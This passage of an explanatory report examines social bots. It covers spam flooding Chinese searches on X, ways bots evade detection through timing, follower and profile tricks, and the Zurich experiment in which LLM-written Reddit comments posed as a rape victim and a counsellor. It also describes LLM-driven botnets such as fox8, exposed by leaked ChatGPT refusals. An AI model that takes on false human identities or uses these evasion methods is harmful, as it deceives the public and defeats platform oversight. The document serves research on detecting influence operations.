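DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) looked more closely at who was posting. On 13 May 2024, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported on a Chinese spy who had operated in Australia. People who searched X for "Australia" in Chinese that day found spam instead of reactions to the story. DFRLab collected more than 1,000 spam accounts from searches in mid-May and thought the real number was many times higher.

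Much of the spam advertised sports betting, and it used the names of countries and cities with popular teams. DFRLab followed the links and found gambling sites that seemed to work. Searches for Chinese cities mostly turned up ads for sexual services. No account advertised both, which suggested to DFRLab that different people ran the betting accounts and the sex accounts.

DFRLab also found a likely supplier, a Telegram channel selling software that let customers connect a set of X accounts and choose which keywords to spam. In June 2024, the channel advertised the software with a screenshot of accounts posting under "European Cup" in Chinese, during the European football championship. The betting picture in those posts was nearly identical to one in the "Australia" spam a month earlier.

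Accounts sold for less than fifty cents each, so a thousand would have cost under $500. By its own figures, one seller sold 9,000 Twitter or X accounts between February 2023 and May 2024, while its stock grew from about 1,400 to 44,000. At that rate, the stock would last about six years. The seller once cut its prices to clear some of it. DFRLab thought this might mean that dealers were finding it easier to register accounts on X, if the figures were accurate.

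All the spam accounts active in May were created in April. DFRLab thought operators left new accounts idle for a few weeks so that X would be less likely to catch them, then replaced each batch as X banned it.

DFRLab concluded from this that the 2022 bots had been "genuinely trying to promote their services" and had suppressed the protests by coincidence. This was a change from 2022, when its researchers told NPR that flooding was a known Chinese government tactic and that reactivated dormant accounts were a hallmark of such operations.

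The working links are good evidence that somebody wanted customers, but they date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of who paid for what in November 2022. They also don't rule out a mix of commercial and political motives, because a government that wanted to bury a protest could pay existing spammers to post more for a weekend, and the advertisements would look the same.

DFRLab's own report gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. In mid-2024, bots sent insults and death threats to Vicky Xu, a journalist who had led a well-known report on forced labour in Xinjiang. Several accounts apparently revealed by mistake which shop had sold them. DFRLab thought the Chinese state was probably behind the harassment. If so, state operators were buying accounts from the same dealers as spammers and scammers, and an account's name, age and seller are poor evidence of who is using it.

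### Bier's claim of 5 to 10 million accounts

On 30 January 2026, an X user complained that spam and illicit advertisements had made Chinese searches nearly unusable. Nikita Bier, X's head of product since July 2025, replied that the Chinese government flooded search results with porn "whenever there is political unrest", to stop its citizens from finding real-time information. When asked how the flooding could continue after X had restricted new accounts, he said the government had "a pool of 5–10 million accounts" from before the restrictions. NTD's *China Floods Elon Musk's X With Porn During Unrest to Bury Dissent* (2026), which quotes the exchange, reports that Bier gave no details of how X had identified the accounts.

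The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* (2026) objected within days. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), which publishes The Strategist, has documented many Chinese influence operations and had no reason to protect Beijing. The article complained that Bier had been explicit about intent and scale but not about evidence. X had not released data, explained the figure or named any accounts. Before Musk bought it, Twitter had regularly shared such data with outside researchers, including ASPI. The article also suggested that X might have to give regulators more information under the EU's Digital Services Act.

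Bier's claim still deserves some weight because X has data that Thiel and DFRLab didn't, including when and how an account registered, which internet addresses and devices it used, and which other accounts shared them. Thomas and colleagues needed this kind of information to expose the Russian bots.

But even these records might not prove the claim. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes years of work on networks that platforms had removed. Technical signals could give Twitter confidence that someone was running a network from China, but didn't always establish who it was or whether the government directed it. Bier's statement combines the questions of where the accounts are run and whether the government directs them. His evidence could be an order that X traced to a ministry, or only a large number of accounts in China that post porn.

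The size of the pool doesn't help much in judging intent. Holding 5 to 10 million accounts would take 110 to 230 dealers with 44,000 each, which seems a lot for an ordinary market in spam accounts. But NTD reports that between July and December 2024, X took down 335 million accounts it suspected of spamming or manipulating the platform. Bier's pool is 1.5% to 3% of that number, so it could also be left over from many unconnected spammers.

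X had reasons both to accuse the Chinese government and to avoid doing so. Blaming a foreign government for a broken search page is less embarrassing than admitting to failing to stop escort ads. But Musk also runs Tesla, which has its largest factory in China, and he has rarely accused Beijing of manipulating X.

A feature that X introduced in late 2025 might offer a partial check. It uses an account's internet addresses to show the country where the account is based, and Bier called it "99.99% accurate". Domino Theory used it to find accounts based in China that seemed to connect without a VPN, which ordinary users there shouldn't be able to do. The accounts it describes mostly repeated Communist Party messages. It would support Bier's claim if the porn accounts had the same kind of access, but a negative result would prove little because a state operator can also use a VPN.

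Bier and Thiel may not contradict each other. Bier described what the government does in general and did not present a study of 2022, while Thiel's searches ended in December of that year. The spam could have begun as ordinary advertising and later become a tool of the state. Outsiders could test Bier's claim, though, because if the government does this "whenever" there is unrest, spam should rise with each period of unrest and fall afterwards. The spam of early December 2022 and May 2024 doesn't fit this well, because both appeared without large protests to hide. But it doesn't refute Bier, since the government could be adding to spam that never stops.

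### The Tiananmen anniversary in June 2026

The anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre of 4 June 1989 would be an obvious time for such a flood. Shortly before the 2026 anniversary, Zhou Fengsuo, a student leader in 1989 who now runs the organisation Human Rights in China, complained that porn bots on X were becoming "more aggressive and far more numerous" and drowning out remembrance. Zhang (2026) reports this in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, an article for The Epoch Times, a newspaper with ties to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Zhang also quotes Luo Xiang, a critic of the government, who reported in May having blocked about 1,000 accounts in two days and more than 24,000 in total.

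Both are experienced users and probably did see more spam, but neither gave a count of posts over time. People preparing for an anniversary search for it more often, so they would see more spam even if its volume stayed the same. Betting advertisers might also have been unusually active because the 2026 World Cup began on 11 June, a week after the anniversary.

Human Rights in China's *The 37th Anniversary of the June Fourth Tiananmen Massacre* (2026) describes that year's online censorship in detail, including restrictions on sharing Taylor Swift's album *1989*. It doesn't mention spam in X's search results, although Zhou runs the organisation. This may only be because the document focuses on Chinese platforms.

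Commemorative posts still reached a large audience. Tweets by Teacher Li, a prominent Chinese blogger, that included material from Human Rights in China got more than 10 million views on X, according to the organisation's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026). The spam, whatever its purpose, therefore didn't keep the subject off the platform. But the views aren't evidence that searches were usable, because Teacher Li's followers could see the posts without searching.

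### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The spam has three possible explanations. It may be advertising that would have appeared anyway and hides protests as a side effect. It may be opportunistic, with advertisers posting more under a city's name when they notice more people searching for it. Or someone may have designed it to hide the protests. Readers would see the same thing in each case, so the number of buried posts can't show which explanation is right. The table shows what better data should look like.

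| Data | Side effect | Opportunism | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam volume, including removed posts | Doesn't follow the news | Rises with any busy topic, including football | Rises with unrest but not with equally busy harmless topics |
| Places named | The usual cities, in China and abroad | Wherever searches increase | Places with protests, especially small ones that advertisers normally ignore |
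| Advertisements | Lead to working businesses | Lead to working businesses | May lead nowhere, unless the state hires real advertisers |
| Control of the accounts | Many separate businesses | Many separate businesses | A common operator or client with links to the state |

On present evidence, the best explanation for most of the spam in 2022 is that it was advertising with an unintended effect. The spam began before the fire and grew after the protests, and at least one advertiser answered a prospective customer. A smaller deliberate effort could be hidden in it. Linvill told NPR that the data probably included such an effort, but that "separating the wheat from the chaff is really hard".

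X could supply most of the missing data by publishing the hourly number of spam posts under selected place names, when it removed them, and the number of searches. That would avoid survivorship bias and help distinguish the first two columns of the table from the third. Outsiders can do some of this if they choose their search terms in advance and collect posts as they appear, before moderators remove them. Thiel knew of no analysis of the Chinese spam that had done so.

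X doesn't seem to have published any data to support Bier's figure. Bell (2026), in *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining*, reported Bier's departure on 5 August. Three weeks later, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. It said that 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy but, as Zhang notes, didn't say what the rest were doing. Even if all 200,000 had flooded searches, they would have made up only 2% to 4% of Bier's pool.

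Posting times and internet addresses are not enough to prove who directed the spam. In 2023, US prosecutors charged 34 Chinese police officers over a network of fake accounts and said investigators had obtained a guide for staff on how to avoid looking as if they were "flooding" a platform. An equally direct instruction to post escort advertisements under the names of protesting cities, or payments from a ministry to the spammers, would be strong evidence for Bier's claim, but no evidence of either has emerged.

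## How a bot is made to pass for a person

A bot that imitates a person has to withstand closer scrutiny than the accounts behind the spam under Chinese city names, which did damage even though few readers can have taken them for people. Readers and the platform's software can judge the bot by its profile, its active hours, its friends and followers, what it writes and how it replies. By 2017, researchers could fake the first three with a few days of programming. Convincing writing and conversation still needed people until large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) made them easy to automate too.

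### Profiles and daily rhythms

A name, a photograph and a short biography are as easy to copy as they are to check. Ferrara and colleagues describe bots that stole real people's pictures and links and used slight variants of their usernames. Some "cloned" a user more thoroughly by contacting the person's friends and posting about the same topics at similar times.

People could still identify some bots by their profiles. Ferrara and colleagues review a 2013 test in which experts and hired online workers judged profiles from Facebook and Renren, a Chinese social network. The average worker did not do well alone, and the hired workers got worse as they went on. But when several people judged each profile and the majority decided, they almost never mistook a real user for a bot.

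An account's age is harder to fake than its photograph, because a five-year history takes five years to build. But an operator who doesn't want to wait can buy an old account, as the sellers of Turkish trends probably did.

Early bots also posted far too much and at all hours, as the Syrian botnet did. Detectors therefore measured the gaps between posts and checked whether activity rose and fell over the day as a person's does. A programmer can defeat these checks by limiting the bot's daily posts, stopping it from posting overnight, and randomly varying its posting times so that it doesn't post at exactly 8:00 every morning.

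### Friends and followers

Social ties looked like a better test because a bot can't create them without other people's cooperation. Designers of some detection systems assumed that real users would reject strangers, leaving fake accounts connected mostly to each other. Their systems therefore classified an account with links to real users as real, a principle Ferrara and colleagues call "innocent by association".

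For *The Socialbot Network* (2012), Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran a group of coordinated bots on Facebook for eight weeks and had them send friend requests. Up to 80% of the attempts succeeded, and Facebook's defences were not effective enough to stop the infiltration. Depending on users' privacy settings, the bots could then see personal information, including that of people who had never accepted a bot's request.

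The 80% is a best case. *Accelerating Graph Processing on Hybrid Systems*, a set of slides that describes the experiment, reports that 100 bots sent about 9,600 requests and people accepted 35.7% of them. Acceptance depended heavily on mutual friends. According to Ferrara and colleagues, over 20% of users accepted requests indiscriminately, and over 60% accepted requests from accounts that shared at least one contact with them.

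A bot's early successes make later ones easier, because it looks like a friend of a friend to the next people it approaches. Suppose a bot sends 50 requests to strangers and 20% accept, which gives it 10 friends. If it then sends 50 requests to friends of those 10, and 60% accept, it gains another 30.

Twitter was easier still, because following a stranger there is normal and usually needs no permission. *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (Freitas, Benevenuto and colleagues, 2015) noted that Twitter users had difficulty telling socialbots from the people in their networks. Ferrara and colleagues cite earlier work by Freitas's team on how bots got into popular discussions. The software picked out keywords, searched the web for matching material and posted what it found. This let a bot stay on topic without understanding it, but didn't equip the bot to argue.

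### An experiment in which people did the writing

For *Social Bots* (2017), Grimme, Preuss and colleagues built bots to find out which parts of imitating a person took the most effort. Their simplest bot replied automatically to tweets on a chosen subject. It took about 30 lines of code and less than an hour to write, but it would not have passed for a person because it replied instantly and at all hours.

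For the main experiment, the researchers worked with the German television channel ProSieben and set up 30 fake Twitter profiles. All the bots ran the same program, but each had its own interests, daily rhythm and level of activity. To gain followers, a bot followed people who seemed likely to follow it back, waited about 24 hours and unfollowed those who hadn't. Unfollowing them also kept the number of accounts it followed in proportion to its followers, which mattered because a lopsided ratio is a common sign of automation.

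After eight days of this, the bots had about 1,350 followers between them. Half the bots had started by following each other, so the total may include some of those follows. The bots then promoted two humorous hashtags. One briefly entered Germany's top 100, but neither became a significant trend. When the researchers revealed the deception, some followers were amused, while others were disappointed, angry or unwilling to believe it.

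People wrote everything the bots posted. The program had taken less than two days to develop, and creating the 30 accounts was more tedious. But Grimme and colleagues judged that software capable of writing intelligent, creative posts would have taken far more effort than everything else. Posts built from templates would have been repetitive, and the chatbots of the time could answer simple questions in a narrow field but couldn't join an open discussion. The researchers concluded that the easiest convincing bot to build was a hybrid, in which software managed the timing and the followers and a person wrote the posts.

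The hybrids also largely evaded BotOrNot, the program used for the Mexican bot estimates. Their scores ranged from 37% to 60% and averaged 48%, too near the midpoint to suggest either a bot or a person. Their friendships, networks and timing looked no different from those of ordinary German accounts. As a group, they scored significantly higher than a sample of ordinary users, partly because the accounts were new and the language of their tweets was unusual, but only someone who already knew which accounts were hybrids could see that difference.

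### What language models changed

Seven years later, researchers at the University of Zurich reversed this division of labour. AI software wrote all their Reddit comments, and the researchers only read each one before it went up. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they secretly ran the accounts on r/changemyview, a forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it, and they award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind, even slightly.

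The team's unpublished write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how this worked. A language model first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The program randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model read up to 100 of the author's earlier posts and comments and guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the reply could take these into account. In the third, "community aligned" condition, the reply came from a model trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

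The software drafted 16 replies to each post. A language model compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament, and the winner went online after a random delay of 10 minutes to three hours, usually about 15 minutes. The delay addressed the old problem of timing. The software also wrote a new argument for each person, which Grimme's team had thought too expensive.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024 and long since surpassed. An operator who doesn't care about harmful posts could also skip the human check, and each additional comment would then cost little more than running the models.

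### Did the Reddit bots change people's minds?

The write-up reports these results, based on 478 posts:

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Rank among regular commenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% | 99th percentile |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% | 98th percentile |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% | 88th percentile |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% | – |

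The 3% baseline makes the bots look better than they were, since it includes everyone who replied directly to a post, however little effort they made. Ranking the bots among people who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year is fairer, and by that measure the generic and personalised bots still did about as well as the forum's best debaters.

Personalisation hardly helped. The gap between 18% and 17% is far smaller than the margin of error, so guessing a stranger's age and politics may have added nothing. In an earlier controlled trial, by contrast, a language model lost much of its advantage over human debaters when it had no personal information about its opponents. Copying the forum's own style worked worst of all, so sounding like a regular does not explain the deltas.

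Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, called the study methodologically weak because it had no controls for bots, trolls or deleted posts, and the software might have been persuading other software. The complaint about deleted posts is only partly fair, because the team excluded them, reducing the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. But if people who ignore the replies they get are more likely to delete their posts, the exclusion raises the bots' success rate. The team didn't report in its write-up whether the human baseline also excludes deleted posts.

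A delta is also a courtesy in a debating forum, where people have asked to hear the other side, and nobody checked whether the change of mind lasted a week. Controlled experiments give better evidence that machine-written arguments can shift opinions. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* found that messages from language models changed attitudes about as much as messages from ordinary people. According to Stanford Sociology's summary, the experiments involved 4,829 Americans in late 2022 and used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the results are now a lower bound on what language models can do. Readers rated the AI messages' authors as more factual and logical, and the human authors as more original.

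### False biographies

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the bots arguing on Reddit posed as people including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

Reddit later let the forum's moderators release the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed all 1,532 of them and found that 43% claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession, a nationality or an experience. About 65% appealed to personal experience and 75% to outside sources such as laws or research. Only 4% cited formal credentials. More than nine in ten disagreed with or corrected the other person, but nearly three-quarters also conceded something.

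A language model did the coding, and the researchers checked its work on identity in only 100 cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Jaidka and Ahmed also say the bots appealed to authority far more often than people on the forum do, but they base this comparison on earlier studies of human comments, not on replies in the same threads.

False biographies make the persuasion results harder to interpret. A reader who gives a delta to "a trauma counsellor" may be responding to the argument or to the counsellor's supposed experience. The released data don't show which condition or model produced each comment, so we can't use them to separate the two. The distinction hardly matters to an operator. The false nurse in Corvell would be more convincing with 20 years of invented anecdotes than with a good argument alone.

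### The dispute over the experiment

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The moderators objected that nobody had consented, that the forum bans AI-generated comments and that the bots had used false identities. Casey Fiesler, who studies information science at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

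The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the study, saying that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers then apologised more fully, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The university promised stricter reviews, including consulting online communities before experimenting on them.

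The scope of the ethics committee's approval remains disputed. According to the write-up, the committee approved the study. The university says the committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding. Alpert and Adams say the team later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without seeking new approval. They also report that the team falsely stated in its instructions to the models that the users had given informed consent.

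The argument that there was no other way is weak. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything. That method can't show how people react when they believe they are talking to another person, which was the point of the Zurich study. But the team never asked the moderators, who said they were happy to help researchers who asked first.

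### Did anyone notice?

According to the write-up, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Some may have been suspicious and said nothing, but it is still striking that nobody complained in four months on a forum full of people practised at arguing.

Reddit's software did better than its users at detecting the accounts. The company had removed 21 of the 34, according to Alpert and Adams, and apparently missed the other 13. A spokesperson told Research Live that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, but the company didn't say how. It could have used technical signals such as shared connections, which readers can't see and which don't depend on how well a bot writes.

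### Tests of whether people can tell

Other recent studies tested people directly, and most used only text. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news articles from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish human writing from that of six language models. This was true even of small models that anyone can download. But the study tested only writing, while a social media account also has a profile, a history and friends.

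*When Detection Fails* (2025) used tweets, which are closer to what a social bot writes. Participants found tweets from fine-tuned models, which were trained further on example tweets, harder to spot than those from the standard version. They expected AI writing to be formal, correct and generic, with too many emojis and hashtags. An operator can train most of these habits out of a model, and a reader who relies on them may mistake a careful human writer for a bot.

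Conversation gives people more clues for spotting a bot. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school students played a live game in which AI agents copied individual players' writing styles. Students had to find the impostors while convincing everyone else that they themselves were human. They used language, social cues, and the fact that a program has no body. That last cue is much less useful with a stranger on X than among classmates.

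*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to real social media. For five days, 80 bots promoted four political or scientific views on a platform built for the study. The bots had learned by trial and error, with rewards for gaining followers and changing opinions and penalties when the platform's detector suspended them. Of the 225 people recruited, 86 took an active part. They reported suspected bots every day and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

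Participants reported 42 of the 80 bots at least once. When the researchers gave more weight to reports from people who had proved good at the task, they identified 41 bots and made fewer false accusations. Precision, the share of accused accounts that were bots, was then 0.67, and recall, the share of bots caught, was 0.51. Participants got no feedback on whether their reports were right, and they did not measurably improve over the five days.

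These numbers would look much worse on an ordinary platform. La Gatta and colleagues say they tested people on all 305 accounts, but their accuracy figures fit only if the test covered just the 80 bots and the 86 active participants, 166 accounts in all. On that count, nearly half of the accounts were bots, and people mistook 20 of the 86 humans, or 23%, for bots.

If the same crowd judged 10,000 accounts of which 5% were bots, the low end of the estimate for Middle Eastern hashtags, it would catch about 256 of the 500 bots but also accuse about 2,200 of the 9,500 people. Roughly nine in ten accusations would be wrong. People who aren't looking for bots or earning a bonus for finding them would presumably accuse fewer humans, but they would also miss more bots.

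On the other hand, the experiment's bots had learned to evade software rather than human readers, so bots trained against people might be harder to spot. La Gatta and colleagues report that participants who interacted more with bots were better at identifying them. The researchers think that engagement teaches people how bots behave, but attentive participants may also have simply looked at more accounts.

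### AI swarms and faked consensus

The Reddit experiment tested what one convincing stranger can do. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), a group of 22 researchers that includes specialists in misinformation, networks and AI, are more worried about many strangers who appear to agree. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

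Their central argument is that following a crowd can be sensible only if its members judge independently. People take their cue from what others seem to think, often more than from evidence, and the combined judgment of an independent crowd is often better than an expert's. But if one operator runs the whole crowd, each additional voice makes people more confident without giving them more information.

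A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. A reader in Corvell thinks it equally likely that the hospital is safe or unsafe. Ten accounts that seem to belong to different nurses say it is unsafe. The reader assumes that a nurse is 1.5 times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. For n independent nurses, the odds that the hospital is unsafe become

1.5ⁿ to 1

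If a reader starts with even odds that a claim is true, and each nurse's independent post multiplies those odds by 1.5, ten posts raise them to about 58 to 1, or 98% certainty. If all ten accounts repeat what one real nurse believes, the odds should be only 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If an operator would have posted the same thing whether or not it was true, the odds should stay even. The reader can become overconfident just by counting one source ten times, even if no single post is especially persuasive.

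Older botnets also tried to pass as people, but their copied messages made the common source easy to see. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm could give each account its own slang, photograph and posting rhythm, leaving less suspicious similarity for detectors to find. It could also try thousands of versions of a message and keep the ones that worked. They add that cheap AI-written spam could fill feeds until human conversation became hard to find.

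Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional and acknowledge that platforms, markets and public scepticism could limit them. They also mention the best-known reason for doubt. In 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this shows the limits of relying on human labour, and that AI could remove those limits. But if the Russian accounts failed because they mostly reached a small audience, better and cheaper writing wouldn't be enough. A swarm would also have to reach communities that don't already agree with it.

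The experiments so far support parts of the argument better than the whole. The Reddit bots had convincing personas and could tailor their comments to each person, but they left 1,532 comments on 1,515 threads. They almost never appeared together, so the experiment didn't test whether bots can fake consensus. Grimme's bots did act together and failed to start a trend, though they had only 30 accounts and relied on human writers. The bots in La Gatta's experiment came closest to a swarm. A single program directed 20 of them in each campaign and adapted as it went, but a few dozen people still caught about half of them.

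*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to Mali and Ethiopia, also treats swarms as a plausible near-future danger, with their full capabilities "emerging rather than entrenched". It recommends defining swarms by observable traits, such as persistence, adaptation and the division of tasks between accounts, which would help keep the term from covering every campaign that uses a chatbot. Investigators have already found AI-written comments and personas in real influence campaigns, but an operator can generate those one at a time without a swarm.

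Schroeder and colleagues doubt that a swarm of friendly bots could argue back against a hostile swarm on equal terms, because outrage spreads more easily than civil argument and honest operators can't pretend to be people. They place more hope in monitoring for coordinated behaviour and in ways to prove that an account belongs to a person, though they warn that such proof could exclude people without identity documents and endanger dissidents who need to stay anonymous.

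Exposing a swarm could also help its operator. Once people know that a crowd may be artificial, they can dismiss a real one as fake, and a real nurse in Corvell may have to prove she exists before people listen to her about the hospital.

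## Imitating bots found in use

Experiments show what imitating bots can do, but much of what we know about those in real use comes from their operators' mistakes.

### fox8 and the phrase that exposed it

In 2023, ChatGPT often answered forbidden requests with a stock refusal that included the words "as an AI language model". A program that posts whatever ChatGPT returns will post the refusal too. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets posted by 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023.

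Yang and Menczer checked 100 of these accounts by hand and found that 76 probably belonged to people who were sharing or joking about ChatGPT's answers. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets, copied their articles from real ones and urged visitors to install suspicious software. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of these sites. Yang and Menczer named the botnet fox8, after the site fox8.news.

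The fox8 accounts looked fairly convincing individually. Most were over seven years old, and they had an average of 74 followers. Their profiles usually had a description, often about cryptocurrency, which the accounts mainly promoted. Many posted selfies taken from Instagram and other sites. They also mixed different types of posts, with about 26% original tweets, 36% replies and 38% retweets or quotes.

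Real users vary a lot in how much they retweet or reply, but the fox8 accounts clustered around the same mix. Each followed about 13 of the others, and any two were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts from a comparison group of other users who had tweeted the phrase.

Botometer, which judges accounts individually, rated nearly all the fox8 bots as human. OpenAI's own detector of AI-written text did better on a test set that was half fox8 bots and half people. But when Yang and Menczer applied it to 1,986 random accounts, it labelled 815 as bots. They checked the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Some of the others scored highly because they had tweeted little more than "thank you" or "amen".

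The leaked refusals are also a biased sample of what the operator asked for. Yang and Menczer found 1,205 of them, and 81% were refusals to write something harmful. As they point out, harmless requests rarely produce a refusal, so this doesn't mean that most of the botnet's tweets were abusive. Another 12% came from requests that ChatGPT couldn't carry out, such as looking up a tweet to reply to it.

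### Invented Trump supporters on X

An imitating bot with no real followers can still reach people by replying to popular posts. *Digital Yard Signs*, a 2024 report from Clemson University, describes a network of accounts on X that only posted replies. The accounts had about 24 followers each, most of them apparently fake, and never responded to people who answered them.

Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes what was apparently the same network a year later. Alethea, which sells software for finding such campaigns, identified at least 400 accounts. Most of their replies praised members of the second Trump administration, usually 5 to 15 minutes after the original post. The accounts introduced themselves with phrases such as "As a patriotic American" or "I'm a proud Arizona Republican". A language model varied the wording, so a search for identical text would have missed most of them.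 The network averaged 390 posts a day, or about one per account, and was active between about 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. on the US east coast.

However, the accounts hardly posted at weekends, when real people have more time to discuss politics. Most were created in batches on the same dates, and several shared a profile picture. They misspelled the first name of Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary they were praising, and used the hashtag #Trump2021. One posted what looked like an error message from a language model, and Alethea got the same message word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

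The accounts were also inconsistent. After the Justice Department said in July 2025 that it would not release a "client list" in the case of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, some accounts defended the decision and others accused the administration of a cover-up. Alethea thought the model's output reflected the mood online instead of a script. The disagreement alone is weak evidence of automation, because many real users were also angry about the decision. But one account alternately praised and attacked the television presenter Rachel Maddow, which is harder to explain unless the model's replies depended on whatever post it was answering.

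Alethea later reported that other researchers had counted more than 1,300 accounts and suspected that people were supervising the software. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported that a quarter of the posts appeared at more than 200 words a minute. Nobody types that fast, but a person could paste prepared text at that rate.

Nobody has shown who ran the network. Alethea didn't link it to any specific actor, but the researchers cited by The Insider treated it as a case of the United States using bots on its own citizens. Praise for the president's staff doesn't establish that, because a supporter, a contractor or a foreign operator could have written the same prompts.

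### Telegram and VKontakte in occupied Ukraine

An imitating bot needs even less to pass as a person on Telegram than on X. Telegram has no home feed that shows people unfamiliar channels, but many channels let readers comment, so an operator can reach an existing channel's audience through its comments. Other readers see a name and a sentence or two, and may never look at the profile.

DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025), written with the company OpenMinds, examined channels for people in Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. The researchers downloaded 2.9 million comments posted in 110 channels between January 2024 and April 2025. They found 3,634 accounts that commented unusually often or repeated the same comments. After adding more channels, they had 316,790 comments from these accounts in channels about the occupied territories.

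The bots were active at the same hours as real users. They praised Russia and attacked Ukraine's president, but also discussed repairs to the water supply, new roads and local schools. Language models seem to have reworded many of the comments, though only about a third of the texts were unique.

The profiles were carelessly made. Few had photographs, and some of those didn't match the name. Many usernames were random strings of letters, which stayed the same when the displayed name changed, for example from "Maria Gorbunova" to "Xaro. T". The comments were longer than real users' comments and often made little sense. In a few, the bots accidentally criticised Russia. In one case reported in dev.ua's *Russian bot farms use AI to pretend to be humans*, bots blamed Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, for bad weather.

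Most of the bots left isolated comments and didn't talk to anyone. One exception was active only on 11 May 2024, when it posted 1,391 comments in 65 channels and chats, about one every 36 seconds for 14 hours, and adapted its replies to each conversation. DFRLab says that Telegram often removed such busy accounts quickly, but operators replaced them. On 3 September 2024, 124 of the bots stopped posting, and 159 new ones appeared over the next three days.

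DFRLab reports that the bots averaged 84 comments a day in the occupied-territory channels, but its totals work out to only 87 comments per account over 15 months. Either most accounts commented there on only a day or two, or the daily figure is wrong.

Under one post, five of the six comments came from suspected bots. A reader might take them for five neighbours who agree. In a small comment section, a few bots that imitate people can also crowd out other commenters, somewhat as bots that flood a hashtag do.

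On VKontakte, a Russian social network similar to Facebook, the bots did talk to each other. The Moscow Times' *Online, Russia Invents Ukrainians Who Cheer On Its Occupation* (2025) describes fake accounts that posed as Ukrainians and staged replies and even debates on pages run by the occupation authorities. The newspaper found them with Botnadzor, a service that monitors Russian bots. One of the thousands of accounts, "Roman Koshelev", used a profile photograph from a Telegram channel about sports nutrition.

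### Hijacked accounts on Bluesky

An operator can take over a real person's account instead of inventing a person. In April 2026, a natural resources expert called Gilbert, who rarely posted on Bluesky, appeared to share a video blaming a police shortage in France on the country's support for Ukraine. The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026) reports that Gilbert knew nothing about the post. According to Bluesky and researchers at Clemson, somebody had hijacked hundreds of accounts and used them to post fake news reports for a Russian campaign.

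These accounts had genuine names, histories and friends, so the usual profile checks would have found nothing wrong. In Gilbert's case, the clue was a post on a subject he didn't normally discuss. It's not clear how much of the posting was automated, so some of these accounts may not have been bots.

Bluesky has been removing such accounts faster. *Bluesky blocks 8,526 influence accounts over 1 year targeting state-linked activity* (Hong, 2026) reports that the platform deleted 4,907 of the 8,526 between January and late May 2026, usually within hours of their first post. That leaves 3,619 for the previous year, close to the almost 3,600 reported in Heise's *Bluesky*. Operators whose new accounts last only a few hours have a good reason to steal old ones.

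Operators can also keep old accounts of their own. UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys unique bot network on X to influence Armenian elections* describes accounts that had been dormant since they were registered more than a year earlier. They all changed their names at around the same time, which linked them to each other, and then began commenting on Armenian politics. Many appeared to be in the United States. Researchers thought that software ran some of the accounts and people ran others.

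### Campaigns exposed by their prompts

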